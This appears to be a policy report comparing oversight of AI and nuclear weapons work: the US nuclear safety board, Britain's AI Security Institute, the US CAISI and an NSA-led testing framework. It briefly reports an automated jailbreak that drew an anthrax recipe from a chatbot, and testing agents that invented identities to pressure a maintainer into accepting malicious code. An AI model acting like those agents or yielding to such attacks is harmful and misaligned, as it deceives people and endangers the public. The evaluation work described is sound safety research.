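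For one year after losing its quorum, the board could still issue recommendations if the chair and another member agreed. That power expired in January 2026, though in practice it may have lapsed in October 2025, when Lee became the only member left. The department never had to follow the board's advice, but without formal recommendations, the board cannot start the procedure that forces the Secretary to answer in public.

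The board has still functioned better than the privacy board did after the 2025 dismissals. Before leaving, Summers delegated some powers to senior staff, including the power to demand reports. The technical staff continue to inspect the plants, and Lee continues to write to Congress. However, some department officials have cited the lack of a quorum as a reason not to reply to the board's requests. Lee maintains that the department's duty to cooperate does not depend on how many members the board has.

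### The access dispute of 2026

On 10 March 2026 Greg Sosson and another senior official sent new instructions to the managers of the department's sites. If managers thought a request from the board might exceed its authority, they were to withhold the information and refer the request to headquarters. They were not to share draft safety rules at all. Seven weeks later, in *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*, Sosson (2026) told an audience that Congress had created the board because of growing concern about the department's safety record.

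The officials argued that the board only advises, and that its remit excludes weapons safety and the many buildings that are not defence nuclear facilities. They also wanted to keep the executive's deliberations confidential. The limits on the board's role are real, and officials may well speak less freely about a draft when an outsider is listening.

But the law gives the board access to whatever it considers necessary. In a letter of 29 April, the DNFSB (2026) pointed out that the department had made the same claims in 2018 and that Congress had answered them by amending the law. The amended law forbids the board to publish deliberative information, a rule that would make little sense if the board had no right to see it.

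In July the DNFSB (2026) told Congress that its access problems were "the most significant in its history". The Department of Energy had explicitly refused eight requests in six months. It had ended the board staff's longstanding access to certain reports, schedules and meetings, and it was blacking out parts of some documents from the Nevada site. It also refused to hand over the technical reviews behind two permanent exemptions from basic nuclear safety rules at Pantex.

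The board had to abandon some of its reviews, including one of the electrical testers that workers use on nuclear explosives at Pantex, where stray current could be very dangerous. In March the NNSA stopped cooperating while it considered whether the review was within the board's jurisdiction, and it had not announced a decision by July.

Many other requests went unanswered. The Secretary must explain a refusal to Congress, but this duty applies only when the Secretary refuses, so a department can avoid it by not answering. The board reported no formal refusals for the second half of 2025, only delays. In July it began treating long-overdue requests as refusals and also listed them. A better-drafted law would automatically treat a request as refused after a fixed number of days.

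The dispute comes as the department is increasing production and rewriting its safety rules. On 13 August it announced Project Velocity, which revised 46 directives and cancelled four. The department describes this as a move from checking procedures to judging results. In a letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), lawmakers complained that the changes ended standardised reporting of incidents and injuries, and asked the department's acting inspector general to investigate. Neugeboren (2026) reports in *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access to Nevada's* that the board still lacked full access to the Nevada site in late November.

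### What an AI board could copy

Several parts of this design would suit military and intelligence AI. Engineers with clearances could work inside the units that use a system, read its logs, watch exercises and regularly publish notes on whatever is not secret. With the power to demand reports, they could ask each year for error rates, which US inspectors general do not include in their public findings. If they found that a targeting system misidentified too many buildings, the defence secretary would have to fix it or sign a public explanation for not doing so.

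The board's timetable would be too slow for military AI, because the department might retire a model before finishing the work the board had recommended. Even without extensions, the law allows 530 days from the draft of a recommendation to the end of the work: 30 for comments, 45 for the reply, 90 for the plan and 365 to carry it out. The board has about one employee for each facility, and the plants stay in place and change slowly. But an army can copy a model onto thousands of machines and replace it within months, and changes to its settings or instructions can alter its behaviour overnight.

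An AI board would therefore do better to make recommendations about matters that outlast any one version, such as how a department tests models, which changes require a new test and who can withdraw a faulty update. Copying also helps inspectors. Each plant has its own faults, but by testing one copy of a model, inspectors can learn a good deal about every other copy with the same settings, if people use them for similar tasks.

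A body overseeing military AI would find it harder to publish its findings than the nuclear board does. In January 2024 the board publicly warned that Los Alamos had not analysed what would happen if a vehicle carrying radioactive material went off a cliff. But publishing the conditions in which a targeting model fails might teach an enemy how to deceive it.

The board's advice has also depended on political support that an AI board might lack. The people at risk from a weapons plant are its workers and neighbours, who vote, join unions and complain to their members of Congress. Groups near the Hanford and Savannah River sites have followed the plants for years. Those most at risk from a faulty AI targeting system usually live abroad and have no representative in Congress.

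## The UK AI Security Institute

The American nuclear board's engineers have a legal right to enter secret plants and read the Energy Department's files. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) employs people with comparable technical skill, some of them from the intelligence agencies, but it has no such right. Companies give it access to test their models voluntarily. It is part of the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, and its published mission does not include reporting on how British soldiers, police or spies use AI.

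### From taskforce to security institute

In April 2023 the British government announced a £100 million taskforce on the large models behind products such as ChatGPT. The taskforce was supposed to make these models safe and find uses for them in public services, so one team would have promoted the government's use of AI while examining its risks. Ministers later renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce. In November 2023, at a summit at Bletchley Park, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak turned its safety work into a permanent AI Safety Institute. The institute's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), published by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), left the search for public-sector uses with the department. Testing and promotion were now the work of separate teams, though both still answered to the same minister.

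The institute's mandate has changed since then. The first column below is based on DSIT's overview, *AI Safety Institute*, and the launch press release, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. The second is based on a letter to Parliament from Kyle (2025), the science secretary who renamed the institute, and the third on the institute's current mission statement.

| | November 2023 | February 2025 | Late 2026 |
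|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | "Minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI | Build evidence that helps policymakers keep the country safe | Give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI |
| Subjects | Everything from bias and misinformation to loss of human control | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud, child sexual abuse, and dangers from the models themselves | The risks of advanced AI, and ways to reduce them |
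| Audience | The public, in Britain and abroad | Policymakers, with police and defence officials as research partners | Governments |

The institute's remit included weapons, hacking and loss of control from the start, so it changed less than the new name suggests. The main subject dropped was bias, which Kyle left to other DSIT programmes along with freedom of speech. Yet bias is one of the faults most likely to appear in a government's own systems. In December 2024 the *Guardian* reported an internal assessment which found that software the welfare department used to look for benefit fraud recommended people of some ages and nationalities for investigation disproportionately often.

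### How the institute tests a model

A test starts with an agreement between the institute and a developer. DSIT (2026) wrote in its annual report that the institute had such agreements with all the major developers. The government has published general memoranda of understanding with several companies, but these are not legally binding and give little detail on the testing of any particular model. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outside assessors who want non-public information usually sign bespoke contracts, which the public rarely sees, and that the developer can heavily influence the timing and scope of the work and what is published afterwards.

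The institute tests whether it can make AI models help with harmful tasks. In May 2026 a reporter watched four of its experts ask a chatbot for help in making anthrax, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The chatbot refused. The experts then ran an algorithm that sent it thousands of automated prompts until it gave them a list of materials and a recipe. Staff also measure models' abilities, for example by having them attempt a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a skilled human about 20 hours.

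The New York Times reported that the institute had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested. The staff send their findings to the developer, which tries to fix the faults and reports back. The government counts these repairs as the institute's main achievement. In *Artificial Intelligence*, an answer to Parliament, the minister for AI credited the institute with finding many vulnerabilities that companies fixed before release (Narayan, 2026). That is plausible, since companies have good reason to want such faults found early, but outsiders usually can't see the faults or the repairs.

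Companies do not tell the institute how they built and trained the leading models, so it mostly has to judge a model by its behaviour.

The institute's great strength is its speed. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding security flaws that the company did not release it to the public. The institute was the only government body outside the United States with access, and it published findings six days after the announcement.

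### Who can withhold the results

A developer can avoid a bad test result by not supplying its model. After testing, the institute and its ministers decide what to release, and no law requires them to publish anything. The institute shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies. Some of this secrecy is clearly sensible. The reporter who watched the anthrax test agreed not to name the chatbot whose safeguards failed, because readers might try to misuse it.

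In May 2024 the institute published results for five models under colour names such as Red and Purple. Later that year it published tests of named models from Anthropic and OpenAI, carried out with its American counterpart (now CAISI). Its first public overview, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, came out in December 2025, two years after the institute was founded. It showed that models could complete half of a set of apprentice-level hacking tasks, up from about a tenth in early 2024. According to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), the overview combines results from more than 30 models to illustrate general trends. Legislators can use it to see how fast the technology is moving, but it gives a department little help in choosing between two products.

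Ministers are also selective about which tests they acknowledge. In January 2026 an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the institute early access to their latest models. The minister declined to give a "running commentary" (Narayan, 2026, in *Artificial Intelligence*). In March the minister gave the same answer to a question about xAI's chatbot Grok, which had caused an outcry by producing sexualised images of real people, and cited commercial and security sensitivities (Narayan, 2026). But in June a minister volunteered to the House of Lords that the institute had been one of a handful of organisations with access to the Anthropic models Mythos and Fable before their release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

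None of this proves that anyone has buried a bad result, but readers may well suspect it if a government names the models when access makes it look good and cites sensitivity when a chatbot has problems.

On 29 November 2026 the institute's directors wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham, warning that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody can reliably show they will work on more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). The prime minister's office and the institute both published the letter the next day (de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). The frank letter was an easy test of the institute's independence, because it concerned the technology in general and its warning supported Burnham's own campaign for an international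 agreement on AI in 2027. A letter criticising a system that the defence ministry had just bought would be a harder test.

### Staff and money

According to DSIT's annual report of July 2026, the institute has more than 100 technical staff and has tested more than 30 models. The model count was the same in December 2025, so it can't be used to work out how many models the institute tested in between. The government has backed the institute with £360 million, whereas CAISI will receive about $10 million this year. The two sums may not cover the same period, but the British institute is clearly much larger. It pays most staff no more than £145,000 a year, and many gave up far higher pay at AI companies.

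The institute has taken some care over commercial conflicts of interest. Its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, was an early backer of Anthropic and sold the shares after joining. The institute's political ties are closer. Jade Leung advised the previous prime minister, Keir Starmer, on AI while serving as the institute's chief technology officer. In September 2026 Leung became both the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, as the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced. This arrangement gets technical evidence to the prime minister quickly, but it also means that a senior figure at the institute helps shape policy that the institute's tests might call into question.

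### Six weeks without the newest model

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to a limited group of partners without first giving it to the institute. The *Financial Times* found that no company had previously kept a major model from the institute before launch, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Three more models followed on 22 September, one from Anthropic and two from OpenAI. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the institute was not going to get early access to these either.

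The reason, which emerged on 24 September, was that a White House office had asked both companies to hold back new models until American agencies had tested them. An official told Politico this was "because they're American companies", as quoted in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). The stated aim was to secure American systems before allies received the models. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that the episode raised fears in Britain that Washington alone would review frontier AI.

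The White House then reversed course. On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that developers could again share models with the institute, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, put the loss of access at 17 days. Counting from the release of Mythos 5.1, it lasted nearly six weeks. Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that the institute can no longer take privileged access for granted. That seems right, because a company's goodwill does little to help a British tester if the company's own government can tell it to stop.

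### Partners in policing, defence and intelligence

Kyle's letter of February 2025 lists the institute's partners in government. A new criminal misuse team would work directly with the Home Office, the ministry in charge of policing and border control. The institute already worked with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence, to assess what models can do in dual-use science, which has both civilian and military uses. It also drew on the National Cyber Security Centre, the defensive arm of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. In early 2026 the institute's interim director was Adam Beaumont, formerly a senior AI official at GCHQ.

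These partners are nearly indispensable for some tests. The hardest step in making a weapon is often secret, so a university chemist without a security clearance can check whether a chatbot's recipe is accurate but may not know whether it includes that step. Intelligence officers also know which attacks hostile groups are attempting, so the institute can concentrate on those.

One drawback is that the institute serves parts of the state that use AI themselves. Measuring how well a model breaks into networks helps defenders prepare, but it could also help an agency that hacks foreign computers decide which model to buy. The *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*, from the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry, interpreted the defence partnership as a sign that the government was turning to the use of frontier AI in defence and national security.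 That goes beyond the text of the letter, which describes assessing the models, not using them. But the two activities need much the same knowledge, and the public cannot see what the partners do with unpublished results.

A second worry is that the institute depends on GCHQ and the defence laboratory for secret information, which gives it a reason not to criticise how they use AI. This is hypothetical so far, because examining their systems is not part of the institute's published mission.

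### Who examines the British state's own AI?

The government is a large and growing user of AI. DSIT built AI tools such as Redbox, an assistant for civil servants, and Consult, which sorts replies to public consultations, and departments now use both. In October 2026 the government announced that it would extend two pilots in which frontier models had helped to find and fix more than 1,000 possible weaknesses in its computer systems. The institute jointly issued that announcement, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (Cabinet Office, 2026). Having helped to announce the programme, the institute will find it awkward to publish a critical report on it later.

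In late July 2026, during the institute's routine cyber tests, AI agents with internet access tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. They invented online identities to press the project's maintainer into accepting it, according to *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026). The institute disclosed the incident within about a week, stopped the tests, investigated and published the results. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told Parliament that existing good practice would "almost certainly" have prevented this and similar incidents at AI companies. The institute behaved well in reporting itself, but it also ran the investigation into agents it had deployed.

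The main public record of ordinary government AI is a register called the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. Departments describe what each tool does, what data it uses and how people supervise it. The government launched the standard in 2021 and made it compulsory for central departments in 2024. It applies to tools that deal directly with the public or significantly influence decisions about people. Police forces may add their tools voluntarily.

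The register began badly, and the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee found only 33 records on it in January 2025. Departments can leave out information on grounds similar to those in freedom-of-information law, including national security, defence and law enforcement, which removes much of what matters most here. The register does not show how many tools a department has left off for these reasons. Departments also write the records themselves, and their descriptions may not have been tested.

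The National Audit Office, which audits government spending for Parliament, has much of the independence that the AI Security Institute lacks. Its head serves a single ten-year term and chooses what to investigate, and only a vote of both Houses can remove them. In March 2024 the office published a survey of 87 government bodies, of which 37% had deployed AI and 70% were piloting or planning it. But the office examines management and value for money. By law it may not question the merits of a policy, and it does not measure how often a model is wrong.

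Follow-up depends on the departments. The Public Accounts Committee built on the auditors' work with its own 2025 report on AI in government. In May 2026, DSIT's most senior official, Emran Mian, wrote to the committee to extend the timetable for some of its recommendations, according to Beyond The Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026).

Military and intelligence AI gets the least public scrutiny. The Ministry of Defence wrote its own rules for dependable AI in November 2024 and checks its own compliance with them. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's remit includes the intelligence agencies' use of AI on intercepted data, but few of the office's staff are technical. The AI Security Institute is the British body best able to test models, but it does not check how the state uses them, and the bodies that do mostly lack the ability to run such tests.

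### Would a statute help?

The institute has never had its own statute. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models. That November, Kyle told a *Financial Times* conference that legislation would also make the institute an arm's-length body, with some formal separation from ministers. No bill followed. Asked in July 2025 whether the institute would get statutory powers, a minister replied that existing regulators were best placed to deal with most AI at the point of use (Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*). Lloyd (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, gave the Lords much the same answer in October.

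DSIT's official documents of July 2026 confirm that the institute had little separation from the department. The department named two internal units as "functionally independent", a science advisory office and a council on regulation, but not the institute. The institute was also absent from the list of arm's-length bodies in DSIT's (2026) statement on who answers for public money. By the autumn it had moved to the Cabinet Office. In October 2026, Narayan (2026) promised in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* to "legislate wherever necessary". In mid-November, Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote that the institute still had no power to compel companies to share models.

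According to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, an MP said in May 2026 that relying on voluntary commitments was insufficient and asked for enforceable standards, and a member of the Lords made a similar case in June. *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* (oliritchie) argues that the danger was hypothetical when Labour wrote its manifesto and that Mythos has since made it real.

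Parliament also has only loose control over the institute. In September 2026 the chair of the Commons business committee complained that a request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. The institute then offered a date when MPs would be away (Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). A busy summer may explain the delay, but an oversight body legally required to report to Parliament would have found it harder to put off replying.

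Defenders reply that the institute gained access because its arrangements were informal. tomsmilton, in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, describes it as the developers' trusted partner in testing for dangerous abilities. A company that fears a fine will send lawyers and supply only what the law requires, whereas one that wants free expert help may hand over a model weeks early and discuss its weaknesses frankly. The Mythos findings are good evidence for this view.

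The events of September are evidence against it, though a British law would not have solved that problem either. Parliament could forbid companies to sell untested models in Britain, but Anthropic had made Mythos 5.1 available only to American organisations, so the ban would not have applied. A legal power would help with models that companies do want to sell in Britain, and the government could use it sparingly enough to keep most of the goodwill.

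Most of this argument concerns the institute's power over companies. Its protection from ministers is a separate matter, and a more important one for the state's own AI. Parliament could give the institute's director a fixed term, a right to publish and a duty to test the systems that departments buy, without making the institute a regulator. It could also give the institute sweeping powers over OpenAI while leaving the prime minister in charge of its staff, budget and reports on the government.

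## The US AI institute that was told to stop publishing

British ministers decide which of their institute's test results the public sees. The White House went further in June 2026 and told CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, to stop publishing its reviews, according to *The Wall Street Journal*. The centre was publishing again by mid-July, but has since publicly assessed only Chinese models.

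### One office, three names

The Commerce Department created the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 at President Biden's direction. It put the institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurement methods and technical standards but does not regulate anyone. According to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, the institute started with $10 million, about what it gets this year. Its first tasks were to develop safety and security standards for AI models, find ways to authenticate AI-generated content, and give researchers places to test for emerging risks.

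President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on the first day of his second term, and a month later Fortune (2025) reported that the institute faced staff cuts. On 3 June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) called "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) quotes Lutnick's complaint that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". By late October 2026 the centre had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The change replaced "AI" with "SI" throughout its mandate but left its tasks largely the same.

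That mandate, set out on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, keeps the testing but narrows it to "demonstrable risks" to national security, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It drops the wider concern with public safety and the work on authenticating content. The centre is now industry's "primary point of contact" in government and is supposed to guard American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. It must assess the capabilities of both American and foreign models, but the instruction to look for backdoors, security holes and covert influence refers only to adversaries' systems.

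A March 2026 presentation by NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for CAISI, including supporting the adoption of AI throughout the American economy and shaping conditions abroad in favour of American AI. An office that helps American AI win foreign customers has a reason to keep quiet about that AI's faults. This conflict of interest is milder than the one that led Congress to break up the Atomic Energy Commission, because CAISI does not license anything.

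Congress wrote neither mandate, so a commerce secretary can currently change the centre's purpose with a press release, though a bill in the House would put the centre into law. Its leadership is no more secure. In April 2026 the administration dropped its plan to make Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, the director. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that Burns was pushed out after four days, and Chris Fall took over.

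### Testing models before release

Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that the institute signed its first testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. On 5 May 2026 the Commerce Department announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated the two older ones to fit the new mandate and the president's AI Action Plan. The voluntary agreements let the centre evaluate a model before release, assess it again afterwards and do research with the developer.

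The tests take place in classified settings, and for some of them the companies supply models with safeguards reduced or removed, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models*. Commercial models are usually protected both by training to refuse certain requests and by separate filters that block dangerous exchanges the training misses. With the filters off, testers can measure what a model could do for someone who found a way around them.

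Such tests would be very useful for overseeing the state's own AI, because an army or intelligence agency may use a version of a model with fewer safeguards than the public one. The centre has the access needed for this work, but its mandate doesn't include examining how government departments use the models it tests.

Classified settings let testers use secret weapons data, but they make the results harder to publish. The mandate puts CAISI in charge of *unclassified* evaluations, so it is unclear whether CAISI or one of its partners controls the results of classified ones.

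### Defence and intelligence agencies on the taskforce

Those partners meet in a taskforce called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which the institute set up in November 2024 and chairs. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists founding members from the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. They included ten of the Energy Department's national laboratories and, from the Defense Department, the NSA and the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. By May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part.

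Members lend experts and equipment, develop new tests together and attack models to find their weaknesses. Their work covers subjects ranging from nuclear and biological weapons to "conventional military capabilities". Like the British institute, the centre needs secret knowledge that only partners like these have.

But some of the taskforce's members also use AI themselves. The NSA uses it in signals intelligence, and the Pentagon's AI office exists to expand the military's use of it. A finding that a model is unusually good at breaking into networks could help the NSA's hackers as well as defenders. By the time the taskforce finds that a model invents facts, the Pentagon's AI office may already have told commanders to use it.

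None of this proves that a member has ever softened a finding. NIST's announcement describes joint risk assessments but does not provide for publishing them, so outsiders have little chance of learning whether any member has.

### The instruction to stop

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave the NSA and two other parts of the government a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. A week later the *Journal* reported that administration officials had directed CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of models. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) says the newspaper relied on several people familiar with the matter. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* described the instruction as a pause while agencies put the new order into effect.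 It also described a fight inside the White House over who should review powerful models and how much the public should see.

Security is a good reason to withhold some results. A precise account of what a model can do to a computer network helps an attacker choose a tool, and a description of an unrepaired fault helps the attacker use it. Published test questions also become less useful, because developers can train models on them. But a halt on publishing any model reviews is much broader than these reasons justify. It would cover a Chinese model that anyone can download and test, and an American model whose faults the company fixed months ago.

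Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, objected to the instruction in a letter of 26 June to the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios. Budd (2026) cited the *Journal* as his source for the instruction. He argued that CAISI's open findings help other researchers, and that its reports on the Chinese company DeepSeek had exposed serious security flaws, allowing American businesses to avoid unsafe products. CAISI published one of these reports in September 2025 and another, on the model DeepSeek V4 Pro, on 1 May 2026, less than six weeks before news of the halt.

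Budd welcomed the NSA's new role and asked only that officials let CAISI keep working and, "to the extent possible", publish. He based the request more on competition with China than on any right of Americans to know about American models. He also had no law to cite, and CAISI's publications had always depended on the goodwill of the officials above it. By contrast, when the Energy Department restricted the nuclear safety board's access in 2018, Congress could amend a statute that already gave the board a right to information.

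### A report from July

On 17 July, 38 days after the *Journal*'s story and three weeks after Budd's letter, the centre published an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai. The letter may have helped, but there is no evidence that it did. It is also unclear whether officials withdrew the instruction or just made an exception for Chinese models.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is a good example of what publication can achieve. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download the numbers that make it work. CAISI's staff ran it on their own servers and first reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check their setup. They then compared it with other models on public tests and private ones that no developer had seen.

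Z.ai had claimed that the model's coding ability was roughly between that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. The table gives CAISI's scores on two software tests. In the public test, a model fixes real bugs in well-known programs. In the private test, which CAISI wrote, a model rewrites small programs in a different programming language.

| Model | Public test (SWE-Bench Verified) | Private test (PortBench) |
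|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 75.3% | 41.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 60.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% | 78.0% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 89.6% | 80.1% |

GLM-5.2 is about 6 points behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on the public test and 36 points behind on the private one. One possible reason is that the model's training data included material from the public test. That can't be the whole explanation, because the two tests measure different skills and Opus 4.8 also does much worse on the private one. Still, a company choosing a coding model could learn something from the private scores that it could not have learned from Z.ai's claims. On a software test that CAISI wrote itself, GLM-5.2 was significantly weaker than even the older Opus 4.6, although CAISI found the two similar at hacking.

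The results on safeguards were new, because Z.ai had published none. GLM-5.2 refused most requests that were openly about hacking somebody. But it refused none of the ten tasks in which CAISI asked it to build working attacks on a web browser's code without stating a malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions far more often than the American models in the comparison. CAISI warned that anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machine can remove its safeguards.

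A second report followed within a week. CAISI and the British institute jointly tested the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot had launched it on 16 July and planned to release its weights by 27 July (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The press had reported the findings by 24 July, so defenders had a few days' notice of what they might soon face. Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, while the leading American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026).

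### Guidance, benchmarks and a new test platform

By December the centre was publishing regularly. NIST's list of its output also included an item on another Z.ai model, GLM-5.3, and guidance on handling incidents while training and testing AI. On 24 November the centre asked for comments by 22 February 2027 on a NIST draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). The draft gives advice on measuring "uplift", the extra help a person gets from a model beyond what they could do alone. Outsiders need good methods to check anyone's results, but they can't learn from a method how a particular model performed.

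Some findings now reach the public through a private partner. In October the company Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and dangerous uses. It developed the set with the centre, on a subject the government chose. Scale tried the questions on roughly 30 leading models, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The models answered accurately about half the time, and the best did so about two thirds of the time. Even when a model identified a possible harmful use for a question, it usually answered.

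Scale sensibly keeps the questions private so that developers cannot train on them, but readers then have to trust the company, which has interests of its own. In spring 2025 Scale won a Pentagon contract for AI that helps plan military operations, and in June Meta, which develops AI models, bought 49% of the company.

NIST also launched a test platform in July, called Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation. A developer volunteers a model, and NIST runs it on data the developer has never seen. The first three tasks involve analysing images in quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026). The platform does not appear to replace the reports the White House had halted, because a different division of NIST runs it and none of those tasks measures whether a model can hack a network or help to make a weapon.

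### Which models the public hears about

In late 2024, the institute and its British counterpart jointly published tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Since Lutnick renamed it, the institute has publicly assessed only Chinese models: DeepSeek's, two versions of Kimi and two of GLM.

American models appear in these reports as the standard that the Chinese model fails to reach. The GLM-5.2 assessment names them and gives their scores, including some for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the public. The Kimi K3 findings, which came a week later, do not name them. That might be a sign of growing caution in Washington, though the British institute, which shared the work, has withheld model names before.

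In May 2026 NIST said the centre had done more than 40 evaluations. Signal and Syntax's *NIST expands CAISI agreements for pre-deployment frontier AI testing* makes clear that this figure counts evaluations completed, not published. By then the centre had published only a handful of model assessments. The two numbers may not be directly comparable, because one report can cover several models and a model can be evaluated more than once, but most of the work has never been made public.

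Outsiders could most easily have done the published work without the government, since any competent laboratory can download GLM-5.2 and run most of the same tests. CAISI is most valuable when it examines unreleased American models with their filters switched off or compares their answers with classified weapons data. Hardly anyone else can do this work, and it is the work CAISI publishes least about.

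There may be reasons other than favouritism. The centre needs nobody's permission to test an open-weight model, whereas OpenAI or Google could withdraw from a voluntary agreement if it led to embarrassing headlines. Chinese developers often publish little about safeguards, so the centre's findings can add more to what is publicly known. And an unreleased model may have faults that nobody has had time to fix.

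But the result is lopsided, which matters for the government's own use of AI because American departments buy American models. When there is no critical report on a model the Pentagon uses, readers cannot tell whether CAISI found nothing wrong, found a fault and kept it secret, or never looked. The Chinese findings are probably sound, since anyone can check them by repeating much of the work, but they don't show what the centre would publish about a system its taskforce partners depend on.

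CAISI could disclose more without helping attackers. In July 2025 its staff found two security holes in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. Combined with another attack, the holes could have let an intruder take over the agent's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day and chose to describe them publicly that September. A rule requiring the centre to publish its findings once the developer has fixed the problem, or after a set number of days, would take that choice away from the company and the White House.

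## The NSA-led testing framework

In June 2026 President Trump gave the NSA, an intelligence agency that uses AI in its own work, the leading role in judging how well new AI models can hack. CAISI, by contrast, belongs to a civilian agency that writes technical standards. Companies take part in the NSA-led testing voluntarily, but they joined after watching the government force one of them to withdraw its two newest models. The White House has refused to publish the rules.

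### What the order provides

Under Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the Treasury, the NSA (acting for the defence secretary) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks, had 60 days to set up two things.

They had to create a "classified benchmarking process" to measure how well AI models can hack, and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". They also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether a model it is building counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with "other trusted partners", and can then choose those partners together with the government.

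Suppose a company wants to give a few banks and power companies its new model on 1 October so they can find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. It could give the government access on 1 September, and the NSA and its partners would then have the model almost to themselves for a month. The public might wait longer, because the 30 days end when trusted partners, such as these banks and power companies, get the model, and the order sets no date for general release.

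The NSA's director makes the key determination after consulting CISA, two White House officials and others in the Defense Department. NIST, which houses CAISI, is consulted on the design of the process, but the order does not include it among those consulted on the determination. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) noted that the final decision rests with an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body like NIST.

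The order is less clear about what the director determines. It tells officials to set the threshold, "sharing such assessments with AI developers and researchers as appropriate", and then gives "such a determination" to the director. Senator Budd, who objected to the halt in CAISI's publications, took this to mean that the director also decides when to share test results. Tech Policy Press took it to mean that the director has the final say on whether a particular model crosses the threshold. The wording best fits a narrower reading, in which the director only sets the threshold. But Budd's reading may be nearly right in practice, since outsiders cannot see the results of a classified test unless an official clears them for release.

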